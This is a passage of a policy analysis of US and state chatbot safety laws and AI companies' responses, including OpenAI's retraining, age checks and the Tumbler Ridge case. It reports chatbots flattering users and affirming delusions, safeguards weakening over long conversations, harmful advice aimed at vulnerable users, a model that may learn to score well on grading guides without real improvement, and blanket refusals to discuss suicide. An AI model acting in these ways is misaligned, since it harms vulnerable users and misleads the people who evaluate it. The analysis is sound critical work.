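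Bores's argument gets some support from *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), which randomly assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games every day for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises the results for the 183 participants. Replika had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. But people who wanted more social connection tended to see it as more human-like, and people who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with others. A reminder might reduce those effects if it made the chatbot seem less human-like, though the effects might have been good ones. The researchers also didn't randomly vary how human-like Replika seemed, so something else about these users could explain the link.

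A chatbot's behaviour can affect attachment. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that relationship-seeking AI increased people's distress at separation by 6.0 percentage points and their sense that the AI understood them by 10.3. Reliance and self-disclosure rose by 2.7 and 2.5 points. The researchers note that growing attachment isn't necessarily harmful, but a legislator who wanted less of it would have good reason to regulate how companies design companions, which a reminder that the chatbot is not human doesn't change.

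### Trials of warnings and break prompts

*Safety Nudges* (2026) may be the closest thing to a test of reminders. It studied warnings that appeared during chatbot conversations, though these concerned risks in the replies, not whether the chatbot was human. The researchers recommend concentrating on serious concerns, limiting redundant warnings and letting users control how often they appear. Reminding users every three hours that a chatbot is not human, which they already know, does roughly the opposite. But everyone in the study used chatbots first without visible warnings and then with them, so the researchers can't separate the effect of the warnings from other changes between the two weeks. They present their results mainly as evidence of how people experienced the warnings.

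*A Notification Based Nudge for Handling Excessive Smartphone Use* (2025) provides a rough comparison for break prompts. Participants used their phones for an average of 41 hours and 27 minutes in the first week. In the second week they received notifications about their app use, and the average fell by 6%, to just under 39 hours. When the notifications stopped, it rose to more than 42 hours. The rebound makes it more likely that the notifications caused the fall, but unlike standard break prompts, they told people about their own behaviour. Someone in distress may also find it harder to leave a conversation than to put down a phone.

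A break could help a user who hasn't slept, but it wouldn't necessarily keep a chatbot's safeguards from weakening in long conversations, because the user may return to the same conversation an hour later. Steven Adler recommended nudging users to start a new conversation, which would suit that problem better.

### The case for keeping them

Even a small benefit could justify a notice that costs companies almost nothing. The trade groups called reminders burdensome for general-purpose chatbots, but their more specific complaint was about enforcement. California lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and the groups feared that companies would be sued if a glitch made them miss a three-hour notice. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's argument is a better reason for caution because it concerns possible harm to users.

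Reminders may help children more than adults, since children may have a less settled idea of what a chatbot is. That is a plausible reason for California to require more reminders for minors, but the rule works only if the company knows a user's age.

Reminders may also be more useful as part of a wider response. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) calls for frequent reminders, and also for chatbots to stop mirroring delusions and to direct people at risk to human support. Both state laws also require companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Adding a reminder to such measures does little harm unless legislators or companies treat it as a replacement for them.

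Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't reject reminders altogether, but they want researchers to find out how to word them, when to send them and when to pause them. New York's law doesn't prescribe the wording, so a company could randomly assign users different versions and compare the results. Researchers could also compare adults in New York, where companies must send regular reminders, with adults in California, where they mostly don't have to, as long as companies don't show the same notices in both states.

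## Do age limits, crisis protocols and design rules match the evidence?

Most chatbot laws do more than require reminders. Legislators have passed or proposed age limits, parental controls, procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, limits on features that build dependence, and requirements to test products or report on them. These measures address different ways chatbots might cause harm, and some fit the evidence much better than others.

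State legislatures have been the most active. Since 2025, lawmakers in 49 states and the District of Columbia have introduced 464 bills on chatbot safeguards and on AI in areas such as health care, according to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026). California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. Washington State has since enacted HB 2225, which requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI and bars them from generating sexually explicit or otherwise harmful content for minors.

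### Where the federal bills stand

On 29 June 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act by 267 votes to 117. The bill would make online platforms adopt "reasonable policies" on harms such as sexual exploitation and drug sales, and would require parental controls for chatbots, games and messaging, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). States could still pass stricter laws. Much of the package has nothing to do with AI. For example, it would block private messaging for children under 13 and make pornography sites check users' ages (Stanciuc, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, 2026).

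The Senate has its own bills. Its commerce committee approved four of them by voice vote on 5 August, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. The judiciary committee approved a stricter one, the GUARD Act, in April.

| Bill | Main rules that affect chatbots | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | No companion chatbots for under-18s; age checks | Judiciary committee approved it unanimously, 30 April |
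| SAFE KIDS Act | Risk assessments, yearly audits, limits on emotional dependence | Introduced in the Senate, 23 June |
| KIDS Act | Parental controls | House passed it, 29 June |
| CHATBOT Act | Family accounts, parental consent, crisis referrals | Commerce committee approved it, 5 August |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Limits on memory, advertising and manipulative design for minors | Commerce committee approved it, 5 August |
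| Children's AI Toy Safety Act | A study of AI toys and a plan for regulating them | Commerce committee approved it, 5 August |
| Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) | A legal duty to prevent harm to minors, aimed mainly at social media | Commerce committee approved it, 5 August; one senator later blocked a quick vote |

By 9 October the two chambers had not agreed. Senator Rand Paul had objected when a colleague asked the Senate to pass KOSA by unanimous consent, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026). The biggest dispute is over KOSA's "duty of care", which the House left out. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators have called the House package "toothless". So the dispute delaying the chatbot rules is mostly about social media companies' liability, and neither side's position depends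 on why a chatbot writes a harmful reply.

### Age limits

The GUARD Act would ban minors from using what it calls AI companions. Its official text, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), contains both the version Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025 and the committee's replacement.

The committee changed the definition of an AI companion in a way that could decide whether the ban covers ChatGPT. The first version defined a companion as a chatbot "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, companionship or therapy, so OpenAI could have argued that it designed ChatGPT as a general assistant. The new definition depends on what the chatbot does. A chatbot is a companion if it simulates a lasting relationship or "emotional interaction" and meets one further condition, such as persistently showing affection,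 taking part in exchanges that involve "emotional disclosures from the user", or presenting itself as a fictional character.

That fits the evidence better, since Adam Raine and most of the other people in the lawsuits against OpenAI confided in a general-purpose chatbot. It also makes the boundary hard to predict, because the same program might be a homework aid for one teenager and a companion for another, so a cautious company might check everyone's age. Civil liberties groups object that the language is broad enough to keep children from using chatbots for homework or customer service, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill barring children AI chatbots*.

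According to the bill's findings, AI companions can manipulate emotions "in ways that exploit the developmental vulnerabilities of minors" and expose children to grooming, addiction and self-harm. This plausibly explains what is alleged to have happened in Sewell Setzer's case. But the best-documented mechanisms of harm, sycophancy and the weakening of safeguards in long conversations, aren't specific to children, and a ban leaves both in place for everyone who passes the age check.

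Still, one good argument for a ban is that it doesn't require legislators to know how the harm occurs. If a 14-year-old can't use the product, it doesn't matter whether the danger came from the persona, the training or a weak filter. But he also loses whatever was useful about it. In a Common Sense Media survey cited by PYMNTS, 72% of teenagers had used AI companions and a third used chatbots for social interaction or emotional support, so a ban would affect many teenagers who had come to no harm.

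Age limits depend on age checks. Under the GUARD Act, companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until the user proved they were an adult. Typing in a birth date would not be enough. A company could use an identity document, a bank record, age information from a phone's operating system or app store, or another method that gives "reasonable certainty".

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) cites a rate of 99.3% for 13- to 17-year-olds from Yoti, a company that estimates age from a facial photo. Suppose that means the software stops 99.3% of teenagers, and that a service has ten million users, one million of them under 18. About 7,000 minors would get through. If the software also mistook 5% of the nine million adults for minors (an invented rate), 450,000 adults would have to produce documents or lose access. The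 99.3% figure doesn't cover this second kind of error, which matters as much as the first.

Some states have avoided this problem by applying their rules only when a company knows that a user is a child. A Hawaii bill requires "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty", and an Arizona bill protects only "an account holder who is a minor", according to Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*. Some safety advocates consider this wording a loophole, because a company may have good reason to think a user is 13 without being told, especially if the user has no account. A looser standard also has a drawback. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote in a post about the KIDS Act that services trying to avoid liability will have to collect more information about users' ages, according to Roll Call.

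Some news reports made the GUARD Act sound broader than it was. Medill (2026), a student news service at Northwestern University, reported after the committee vote that the bill would make all chatbots verify users' ages. That was true of Hawley's first version, but the committee's text requires the checks only for AI companions. The day before the vote, Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026) stated that the bill would ban chatbots from interacting with anyone under 18, which neither version would do. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) also calls the bill a ban to keep children "off chatbots entirely". The text doesn't require that, though a very cautious company might block all minors anyway.

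### The adults these rules leave out

The committee also narrowed the bill's offence, a change that received less attention. Hawley's first version would have made it an offence to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it "encourages, promotes, or coerces" suicide, self-injury or imminent violence, whatever the user's age. The committee's version raises the maximum fine from $100,000 to $250,000 per offence, but it applies only if the chatbot "solicits, induces, or coerces minors", so adults are no longer protected. The new verbs also cover less. A chatbot that agrees with a suicidal person's reasoning might be said to encourage him, but a prosecutor could find it hard to show that it solicited or induced anything.

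Allan Brooks, Jacob Irwin and Stein-Erik Soelberg were all adults. Only two of the eight suits in the original California petition concern minors. A federal law limited to children would not affect most of these cases, particularly those involving delusions.

Some proposals do cover adults. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, has drafted the *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model law meant to protect all users. It treats chatbots as products whose makers are liable for the injuries they cause, "just like a charger that starts a fire". Two House Democrats introduced a People-First Chatbot Act in July 2026. Otherwise, adults have to rely mainly on the courts. Rulings in these lawsuits could set standards before Congress does, according to Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026).

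### Parental controls

The CHATBOT Act, by Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, relies on parents. Companies would have to get a parent's consent before a teenager opens an account, apply the most protective settings by default, and build "family accounts" that let parents oversee a child's use. If a child on a family account appears suicidal, the company would have to notify the parents and refer the child to help. Parents could also limit a child's time with the chatbot and switch off push notifications and reward features, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*.

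These rules assume that harm develops because no adult can see it. That seems right in some cases. The Raines' lawyer says ChatGPT discouraged Adam from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts, and an automatic alert could reach parents whatever the chatbot advised and whether or not the child was willing to talk. But the alert depends on the company's filters, and OpenAI has admitted that its filters sometimes underrated how serious a text was.

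Daily time limits match the evidence less well. Safeguards weaken as the text of a conversation gets longer, and half an hour a day in the same conversation produces a very long text within a month. To address this, a parent would need a control that starts a new conversation rather than a daily limit.

Ambrose supports parental controls but criticises the CHATBOT Act for requiring companies to keep logs of children's conversations. Some teenagers ask a chatbot about their sexuality or their health because they don't feel safe asking at home. An alert or a log could endanger a child with abusive parents. These risks are a reason to limit what parents can read, but a weaker reason to oppose alerts when a child's life may be at risk.

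### Suicide-response protocols

Many states have adopted or considered crisis protocols. SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including a notice that refers the user to a crisis service. Ambrose lists similar approaches in Oregon, Georgia, Idaho, Nebraska, New Hampshire, New York, Washington and Iowa, and recommends this part of the bills but rejects much of the rest.

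The assumed cause of harm is that a chatbot fails to recognise a crisis or doesn't point the user to help. The review by Elbarbary and colleagues includes such failures, even among commercial mental health chatbots, and a mandatory referral would clearly be an improvement in those cases.

A referral rule would do less about what the Raines allege. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed their son to seek help more than 100 times. If that is right, the chatbot did roughly what a referral rule would require, and the dispute is about what it wrote between those referrals. A protocol that ends with the referral would miss those replies, along with any weakening of safeguards over a long conversation. A protocol that also tested the replies after a referral, late in a conversation as well as at the start, would address the problem much more directly.

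SB 243 also requires companies to report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. According to Ambrose, they must report the number of crisis referrals they issued, their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, and their procedures to "prohibit chatbot responses about suicidal ideation".

The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 suicidal users in a year. One detects 900 of them and sends each a single notice, while the other detects 300 and does the same. The first company would report three times as many referrals, and a newspaper might conclude that its chatbot is more dangerous. The count also wouldn't include harmful replies. If the first chatbot gave dangerous answers to 50 of those users and the second to ten, the companies would still report 900 and 300 referrals. Ambrose says the reporting is about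 the connection between chatbot use and suicidal thoughts, but these figures can't establish one, because they include nothing about what happened to the users or about similar people who didn't use a chatbot.

The wording about prohibiting responses could also lead a company to comply by making its chatbot refuse to discuss suicide at all. The evasive answers in McBain's tests suggest that this might leave more users without a referral.

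### Features that build dependence

Some bills would directly regulate chatbots' behaviour. New York's proposed S9051 would ban chatbots with "outputs that prioritize flattery or sycophancy", and California's proposed SB 1119 would forbid replies that are "excessively sycophantic", according to Ambrose. The federal SAFE KIDS Act would stop chatbots from mimicking human emotions to isolate children or foster unhealthy dependence, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* mentions another approach, a "duty of loyalty" that would bar companies from creating emotional dependence.

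Of all the remedies, the sycophancy rules target the mechanism with the best evidence, but they are difficult to enforce. Ambrose objects that one user may see "please" and "thank you" as polite and another may see them as sycophantic, and a court would have trouble interpreting "excessively". But a legislature could define sycophancy by a test. An examiner could present the same false belief to the chatbot many times, half the time as the user's own idea and half the time as a stranger's. If the chatbot endorsed it in 60% of the first group and 15% of the second, the difference of 45 percentage points would measure how much more often it endorses a false belief when the user holds it. Politeness wouldn't affect that difference, and the law could set a limit on it.

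Other rules in this group are about engagement. Colorado's HB 1263 prohibits points or rewards at unpredictable intervals that encourage children to keep using a chatbot. This treats chatbots like games, which may be sensible for companion apps that have such rewards, but no such feature appears in the research on why ChatGPT reinforced delusions. The version of SB 243 that California's Senate passed by 28 votes to 4 went further and would have prohibited chatbots from manipulating user engagement, according to Tech Oversight's *Conservative Opposition to AI Moratorium Emerges, CA Advances Chatbot Bill*. The final law has no such rule.

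The Youth AI Privacy Act would limit how long a chatbot can keep and use memories of a minor's conversations. At the August session, Cruz argued that parents should be able to choose a longer period, since memory helps with things like learning a language. Senator Maria Cantwell replied that unlimited memory was risky for children. There is little evidence that memory contributes to harm, and OpenAI's safety summaries, which are a kind of memory, made its model's replies safer. A strict limit on memory would need an exception for such summaries.

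The same bill restricts the use of minors' personal data to train models, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). If that data includes teenagers' thumbs-up ratings, the bill would be one of the few federal proposals to affect preference training. The effect would probably be small, because a model that learned to flatter from adults' ratings will also flatter teenagers. The committee also removed individuals' right to sue under the bill.

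### Testing and audits

The SAFE KIDS Act would require companies to assess risks before they offer a chatbot to children and to keep assessing them afterwards. Independent auditors would check each company every year, and the public would get a summary. The bill has gone to the commerce committee but wasn't among the four bills the committee approved in August. Two of its sponsors, John Curtis and Adam Schiff, also back the CHATBOT Act. Cruz's summary of that bill doesn't mention audits.

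A duty to test makes sense if companies release faulty models because they haven't looked for the fault. That fits the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released without testing for sycophancy. An audit can also find a mechanism of harm that nobody had thought of when the law was written.

In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model gave harmful advice mainly to vulnerable users. A yearly audit built on public tests would probably have passed it. To catch this behavior, auditors would need to test long conversations and simulate vulnerable users, but the summary of the SAFE KIDS Act mentions neither. Utah's HB 452 is more specific about the standard for mental health chatbots. Under the bill, testing should ensure that the chatbot poses "no greater risk to a user" than therapy with a licensed therapist.

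Testing would also make the GUARD Act's criminal offence easier to apply. A prosecutor has to show that a company knew about the danger or recklessly ignored it, which is difficult if the company never measured it.

| Remedy | Example | Mechanism it assumes | Fit with the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age limits | GUARD Act | Companions exploit children's immaturity | Partial: works whatever the cause, but only for minors, and also removes benefits |
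| Parental controls | CHATBOT Act | No adult can see the danger | Partial: alerts could help if filters detect the crisis; daily time limits fit poorly |
| Crisis protocols | SB 243 | The chatbot misses a crisis or gives no referral | Good for single replies, weak for long conversations |
| Sycophancy rules | New York's S9051 (proposed) | The chatbot flatters and agrees too much | Good, if the law defines sycophancy by a test |
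| Limits on rewards | Colorado's HB 1263 | Game-like features keep children talking | Weak for ChatGPT, plausible for some companion apps |
| Limits on memory | Youth AI Privacy Act | Stored details deepen the relationship | Weak so far, and could remove useful warning signs |
| Testing and audits | SAFE KIDS Act | Companies don't look for faults before release | Potentially the best, if tests include long conversations and vulnerable users |

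### What legislators relied on

The GUARD Act's five findings cite no news story, lawsuit or study. According to Medill, Hawley shared testimonials at the committee session in April from victims' families, several of whom were in the room. His office then announced in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that the parents of children who had died or harmed themselves "at the direction of AI chatbots" had watched the vote. That wording presents an allegation as fact, because no court had found that a chatbot directed any of these deaths. Most of the 71 news articles in Hudon's review were worded more carefully.

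Before the session, parents Matt and Maria Raine, Megan Garcia and Mandi Furniss wrote in a letter to senators that technology companies "deliberately designed their products and platforms to addict, manipulate, exploit, and abuse" children. Hundreds of other people signed it. The bill's findings also refer to manipulation and addiction. The letter is closer to the legal complaints than to the research, which offers little evidence that OpenAI meant to make people dependent.

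News stories had a clearer role in other cases. California's committee analyses drew on the story of Pedro and on an unsupported claim about the Belgian man who confided in Eliza. In Congress, the best example is a Reuters investigation of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which CSMaP's *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* discusses as a case of children's exposure to sexual content. Schatz wrote to Meta about its chatbots in 2025. According to Semafor's *Uncommon bonds*, Meta responded that its policies prohibit sexualised role-play between adults and minors, and blamed the coverage on "erroneous and inconsistent" notes in an internal document that it later removed.

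Reuters had examined what Meta allowed, and Meta didn't deny that the notes existed. If a company's written rules permit a kind of reply, a law against that kind of reply makes sense. The CHATBOT Act, which Schatz introduced with Cruz the following April, would require reasonable efforts to keep obscene material from minors. The timing doesn't prove that the Reuters story led to this requirement, but well-founded reporting could help legislators choose a suitable remedy in this way.

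The stories told at the August session were often about social media. Cantwell spoke of young people in Washington State who died of fentanyl poisoning after buying pills from dealers on Snapchat. Parents held up photographs of their children who had died. A senator who voted for all four bills that day may have been thinking about social media as much as chatbots.

### Are these old rules for a new product?

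Ambrose bases her argument on this overlap. She works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an industry-supported think tank, and many of its recommendations would suit AI companies. She argues that legislators are copying measures that already failed for social media, such as age checks, bans, warning labels and time limits. Children get around bans and time limits by opening new accounts or borrowing someone else's, and most people ignore warning labels. She also argues that "addiction" isn't an accurate medical term for chatbot use, and that the comparison with tobacco fails because every cigarette contains the same harmful substances while chatbots differ from one another.

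Instead she recommends an optional "child flag" that parents set once on a device and apps must respect. She also wants better parental controls, crisis protocols, more research and clearer legal definitions.

Much of this criticism is fair. The federal packages combine chatbots with social media, and several of the measures borrowed from social media rules target how long a child uses a product, although the evidence points more to what the product writes. A child flag would require far less personal data than identity checks, but it would protect only children whose parents switched it on.

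Ambrose's argument about sycophancy is much weaker. She cites a study in *Science* which found that users prefer sycophantic models even when these give bad advice, and concludes that legislators shouldn't try to remove a quality people want. But that preference is why preference training can produce sycophancy. She also cites research by Anthropic in which only 9% of its chatbot's answers were sycophantic. That average isn't reassuring if most of those answers go to people who are losing touch with reality. Sycophancy rules also can't be called a copy of social media law, since they concern text that the product itself writes.

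She also wants laws to separate companion chatbots from general-purpose ones. She complains that an early federal bill, the CHAT Act, would have covered ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, though their makers didn't design them as companions. A shop's customer service chatbot deserves an exemption, but the case for exempting ChatGPT is weaker, given how many of the lawsuits are about it. Companies have an obvious interest in this distinction, and McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that they are trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products.

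The bereaved parents had answered part of this argument before Ambrose published it. In their April letter they rejected proposals that "place most of the burdens on kids and parents", along with "the bare minimum safeguards Big Tech is willing to support". They didn't name the CHATBOT Act, but it relies on parents and OpenAI had welcomed it. Common Sense Media's *Protecting Kids in the AI Era* similarly argues that technology is "more powerful and persuasive than the notion of personal responsibility" and that only legal requirements will change the whole industry.

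The parents have interests too, since the Raines are suing OpenAI. But they have a point that parental controls put the work on people who can't see how the model was trained or test it before release. The GUARD Act, which they prefer, keeps children away from the model but, like parental controls, doesn't make companies fix it.

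## How did AI companies respond, and to which account of the problem?

AI companies can change a model without waiting for a law. OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress and released the new version on 3 October 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It also introduced parental controls, began estimating users' ages, withdrew GPT-4o and loosened its rule for informing the police. Character.AI and Meta mainly limited what teenagers could do.

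| Change | Where it acts | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI sends sensitive messages to another model (September 2025) | Detection of risk, then the model's behaviour | The Raine lawsuit, though OpenAI says the work had already begun |
| OpenAI's parental controls (September 2025) | Warnings and contacts | The same |
| OpenAI retrains GPT-5 with clinicians' help (October 2025) | The model's behaviour | News stories about delusions; OpenAI mentioned the work before the Raine lawsuit |
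| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors (November 2025) | Access by age | Lawsuits, news reports and regulators' questions |
| OpenAI's age prediction (January 2026) | Access by age | The Raine lawsuit and a federal inquiry |
| OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT (February 2026) | The model's behaviour | Lawsuits over GPT-4o, though OpenAI cited low use |
| OpenAI loosens its criteria for telling the police (date unknown) | Warnings and contacts | Unclear |
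| OpenAI's safety summaries (May 2026) | Detection of risk and the model's behaviour | Both shootings, though the work may have begun earlier |

The order of events is weak evidence of what prompted a change. OpenAI announced the parental controls and the switching between models on 2 September 2025, a week after the Raines sued. It wrote that the work was already under way and that it wanted to "proactively preview" its plans for the next 120 days. If so, the lawsuit may have affected the timing of the announcement more than the content of the plans.

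OpenAI began work on the retraining before the Raines sued, so their lawsuit can't have started it. When the company launched GPT-5 in early August 2025, it said it was working on better tests and stronger safety for users in emotional distress. Newspapers had already reported on users with delusions, including Jacob Irwin, and those stories may have contributed to the work.

### What the October 2025 figures measure

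OpenAI estimated that the retraining had reduced undesired replies in real conversations by 65–80%. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and family doctors had helped by writing ideal replies, rating the model's replies or advising on policy. OpenAI also published results from two kinds of test.

| Type of conversation | Estimated fall in undesired replies in real use, compared with GPT-5 in August | Fall found by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Share of acceptable replies in an automated test, August and October versions of GPT-5 |
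|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27%, then 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77%, then 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | About 80% | 42% | 50%, then 97% |

The automated tests showed the largest improvements. In the first row, unacceptable replies fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%. The clinicians, who judged more than 1,800 replies, found much smaller improvements. However, they compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated test compared it with the August version of GPT-5. If the August version was better than GPT-4o, the clinicians should have found the larger improvement. So either it was no better on these conversations, or the clinicians saw different kinds of cases, or the automated scoring accepted replies that the clinicians would have rejected.

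The scores may be too generous because OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what a good reply looks like, then used the same guides to train the model and to measure its progress. A model can learn to write replies that score well without improving as much at what the guides were meant to measure. The clinicians' judgement is a useful check on this, but they agreed with each other on only 71–77% of replies, so even experts often disagree about what a chatbot should write to someone in crisis.

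OpenAI chose difficult conversations for its tests, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary use. For real use, it estimated a 65% fall in undesired replies but didn't publish the starting rate. That fall would leave 3.5 undesired replies in every hundred if the starting rate was one in ten, but only 3.5 in every ten thousand if it was one in a thousand. None of the figures measures what happened to users, and a reply can fall short of the guide without doing harm.

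Even so, the retraining addressed sycophancy, the mechanism with the best evidence. One of its aims was to stop ChatGPT from affirming unfounded beliefs that might be related to mental distress, which is the form of sycophancy that matters most in the delusion cases. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model. It had approved the April 2025 update without testing for sycophancy, so a permanent test may matter more than any one round of retraining.

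### Changing models in the middle of a chat

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that when a conversation turns to sensitive or emotional subjects, the switching system may send individual messages to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for such subjects (quoted in Willison, 2025). The switch is temporary, and ChatGPT will name the active model if the user asks.

Switching to a second model could help if the first is too agreeable and the second is not. But the second model presumably still has to continue the same conversation. When the New York Times gave two other companies' models excerpts from Allan Brooks's chats, both went along with his delusion. Switching may therefore help less than it seems to once a conversation has gone wrong, unless OpenAI has trained the second model to resist the influence of earlier messages. The system also has to recognise that a message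 is sensitive, which may be difficult when most of the messages are about mathematics, as Brooks's were.

The safety summaries that OpenAI introduced in May 2026 address a different weakness, the model's failure to connect a warning sign with a later request. OpenAI also trained the model to give more weight to risk that builds up gradually. OpenAI reports that in tests it again designed and scored itself, safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting rates, since a rise from 40% to 60% and a rise from 60% to 90% are both improvements of 50%.

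The summaries reduce privacy because they carry something a user wrote in one conversation into another. OpenAI uses them only for serious safety concerns. It rated their factual accuracy at 4.34 out of 5 on average, so some presumably contain mistakes. A mistaken note that someone had been suicidal could make ChatGPT needlessly cautious with that person for a while. This harm is small compared with missing a real crisis, but it would be difficult for the user to notice or correct.

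### Alerts to parents

Parents can link their accounts to a teenager's and adjust the settings, but they can't read the conversations. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company may notify parents by email, text message or push notification if its system and human reviewers find possible signs of acute distress, and it shares only what the parents need to keep the child safe. These limits on what parents see reduce but don't remove the risk to teenagers with abusive parents.

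OpenAI's alerts to parents respond to the Raines' account of a boy whose parents didn't know what he was telling a chatbot. The alerts reach only families who have linked their accounts. The option for adults to name a trusted contact also depends on people signing up, and someone who is hiding a crisis from friends has little reason to do so. OpenAI's description of the parental alerts includes no count of parents who have received one or of false alarms.

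### Keeping teenagers out

OpenAI announced its plan for age prediction on 16 September 2025, less than a week after the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, demanded information from seven companies about children's use of chatbots. OpenAI began to introduce the system in January 2026. It estimates whether a user is under 18 from clues such as the times of day when the account is active, and if so, applies stricter rules on subjects such as sexual role-play and self-harm. Adults whom it mistakes for teenagers can prove their age, but they have to give up some privacy by submitting a selfie or an identity document.

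Character.AI went further, announcing in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November and limit it to two hours a day until then. Megan Garcia had sued a year earlier, so her lawsuit alone doesn't explain the timing. The company cited recent news reports and questions from regulators. It also wrote that open-ended chat might affect teenagers even if its content filters worked perfectly. On that view, the danger comes from the relationship itself, and retraining the model wouldn't remove it. This is close to Garcia's account of her son's death, and ending open-ended chat fits that account well, provided that the company's age checks work.

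Two weeks after Reuters reported on Meta's internal rules in August 2025, the company said that, as a first step, it was training its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or romance with teenagers. This is the clearest case of a company changing a model's behaviour after a news story. The restriction on romance fits what Reuters had found. The restriction on suicide carries the usual risk of a blanket refusal, although Meta said the chatbots would refer teenagers to expert resources. In January 2026 Meta said it would also suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had built a new version with parental controls.

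In 2025 Google widened access to its chatbot Gemini by starting to offer it to children under 13 whose parents manage their accounts. Parents could switch Gemini off, but this safeguard relies mainly on them knowing about the chatbot.

Anthropic doesn't allow anyone under 18 to use its chatbot, Claude, so it has relied more on the model and on detection. In December 2025 it described a classifier that looks for signs of suicide risk and shows the user where to find help. It also published test results in which Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 86% of longer conversations, up from 56% for the earlier Opus 4.1. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but the gap between short and long conversations matches what OpenAI has admitted about its own models.

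### Taking away GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 because, it said, only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. At ChatGPT's size, that could mean hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI didn't present the removal as a safety measure, but GPT-4o was the model in most of the lawsuits. In the 19 users' logs, it had also generated most of the messages that researchers could trace to a specific model.

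If GPT-4o harmed people, retiring it removed the cause, whether that was sycophancy, weak safeguards or some trait nobody has identified. Newer models may have faults of their own, and GPT-5 also produced sycophantic and delusional replies.

Many users were angry, as they had been when OpenAI first replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. Turley explained the switching system in reply to what he called "strong reactions". Some users had chosen GPT-4o for its warmth and found that ChatGPT was passing their most personal messages to a different model. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for a year may feel its removal as a real loss, and a company that sells such a product has some responsibility for how it withdraws it. But strong attachment may also be a sign of the dependence that OpenAI was trying to reduce. The complaints don't show which users were better off with GPT-4o, because people who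 liked a sycophantic model would ask for it back whether or not it had helped them.

The August protests also affected safety by keeping GPT-4o available to paying subscribers for another six months. This public pressure came from users, not from the press or legislators, and it opposed a change in the model.

### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

The violence cases raise a different problem, because the person at risk is often someone who has never used the chatbot.

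O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's handling of the Tumbler Ridge case in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. According to the letter, an automated system detected the attacker's account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". She opened a second account, which a system for catching returning offenders missed. OpenAI discovered it only after the authorities had released her name.

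The Wall Street Journal revealed the ban in February 2026, after the shooting. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* says OpenAI confirmed the report and Solomon summoned the company's leaders to Ottawa. The coverage was therefore correct in its central claim that OpenAI had detected the account, people had looked at it, and nobody had told the police.

Less is certain about what the reviewers thought. According to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), a memo to Canadian ministers dated 24 February, the system had flagged her conversations several times, employees had debated a referral, and the company's leadership had decided against one. O'Leary's letter, sent two days later, mentions neither a debate nor the leadership. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegation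 that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat of serious harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. O'Leary's letter doesn't contradict this, because a company can decide that a case falls short of its threshold even if some of its staff argued otherwise.

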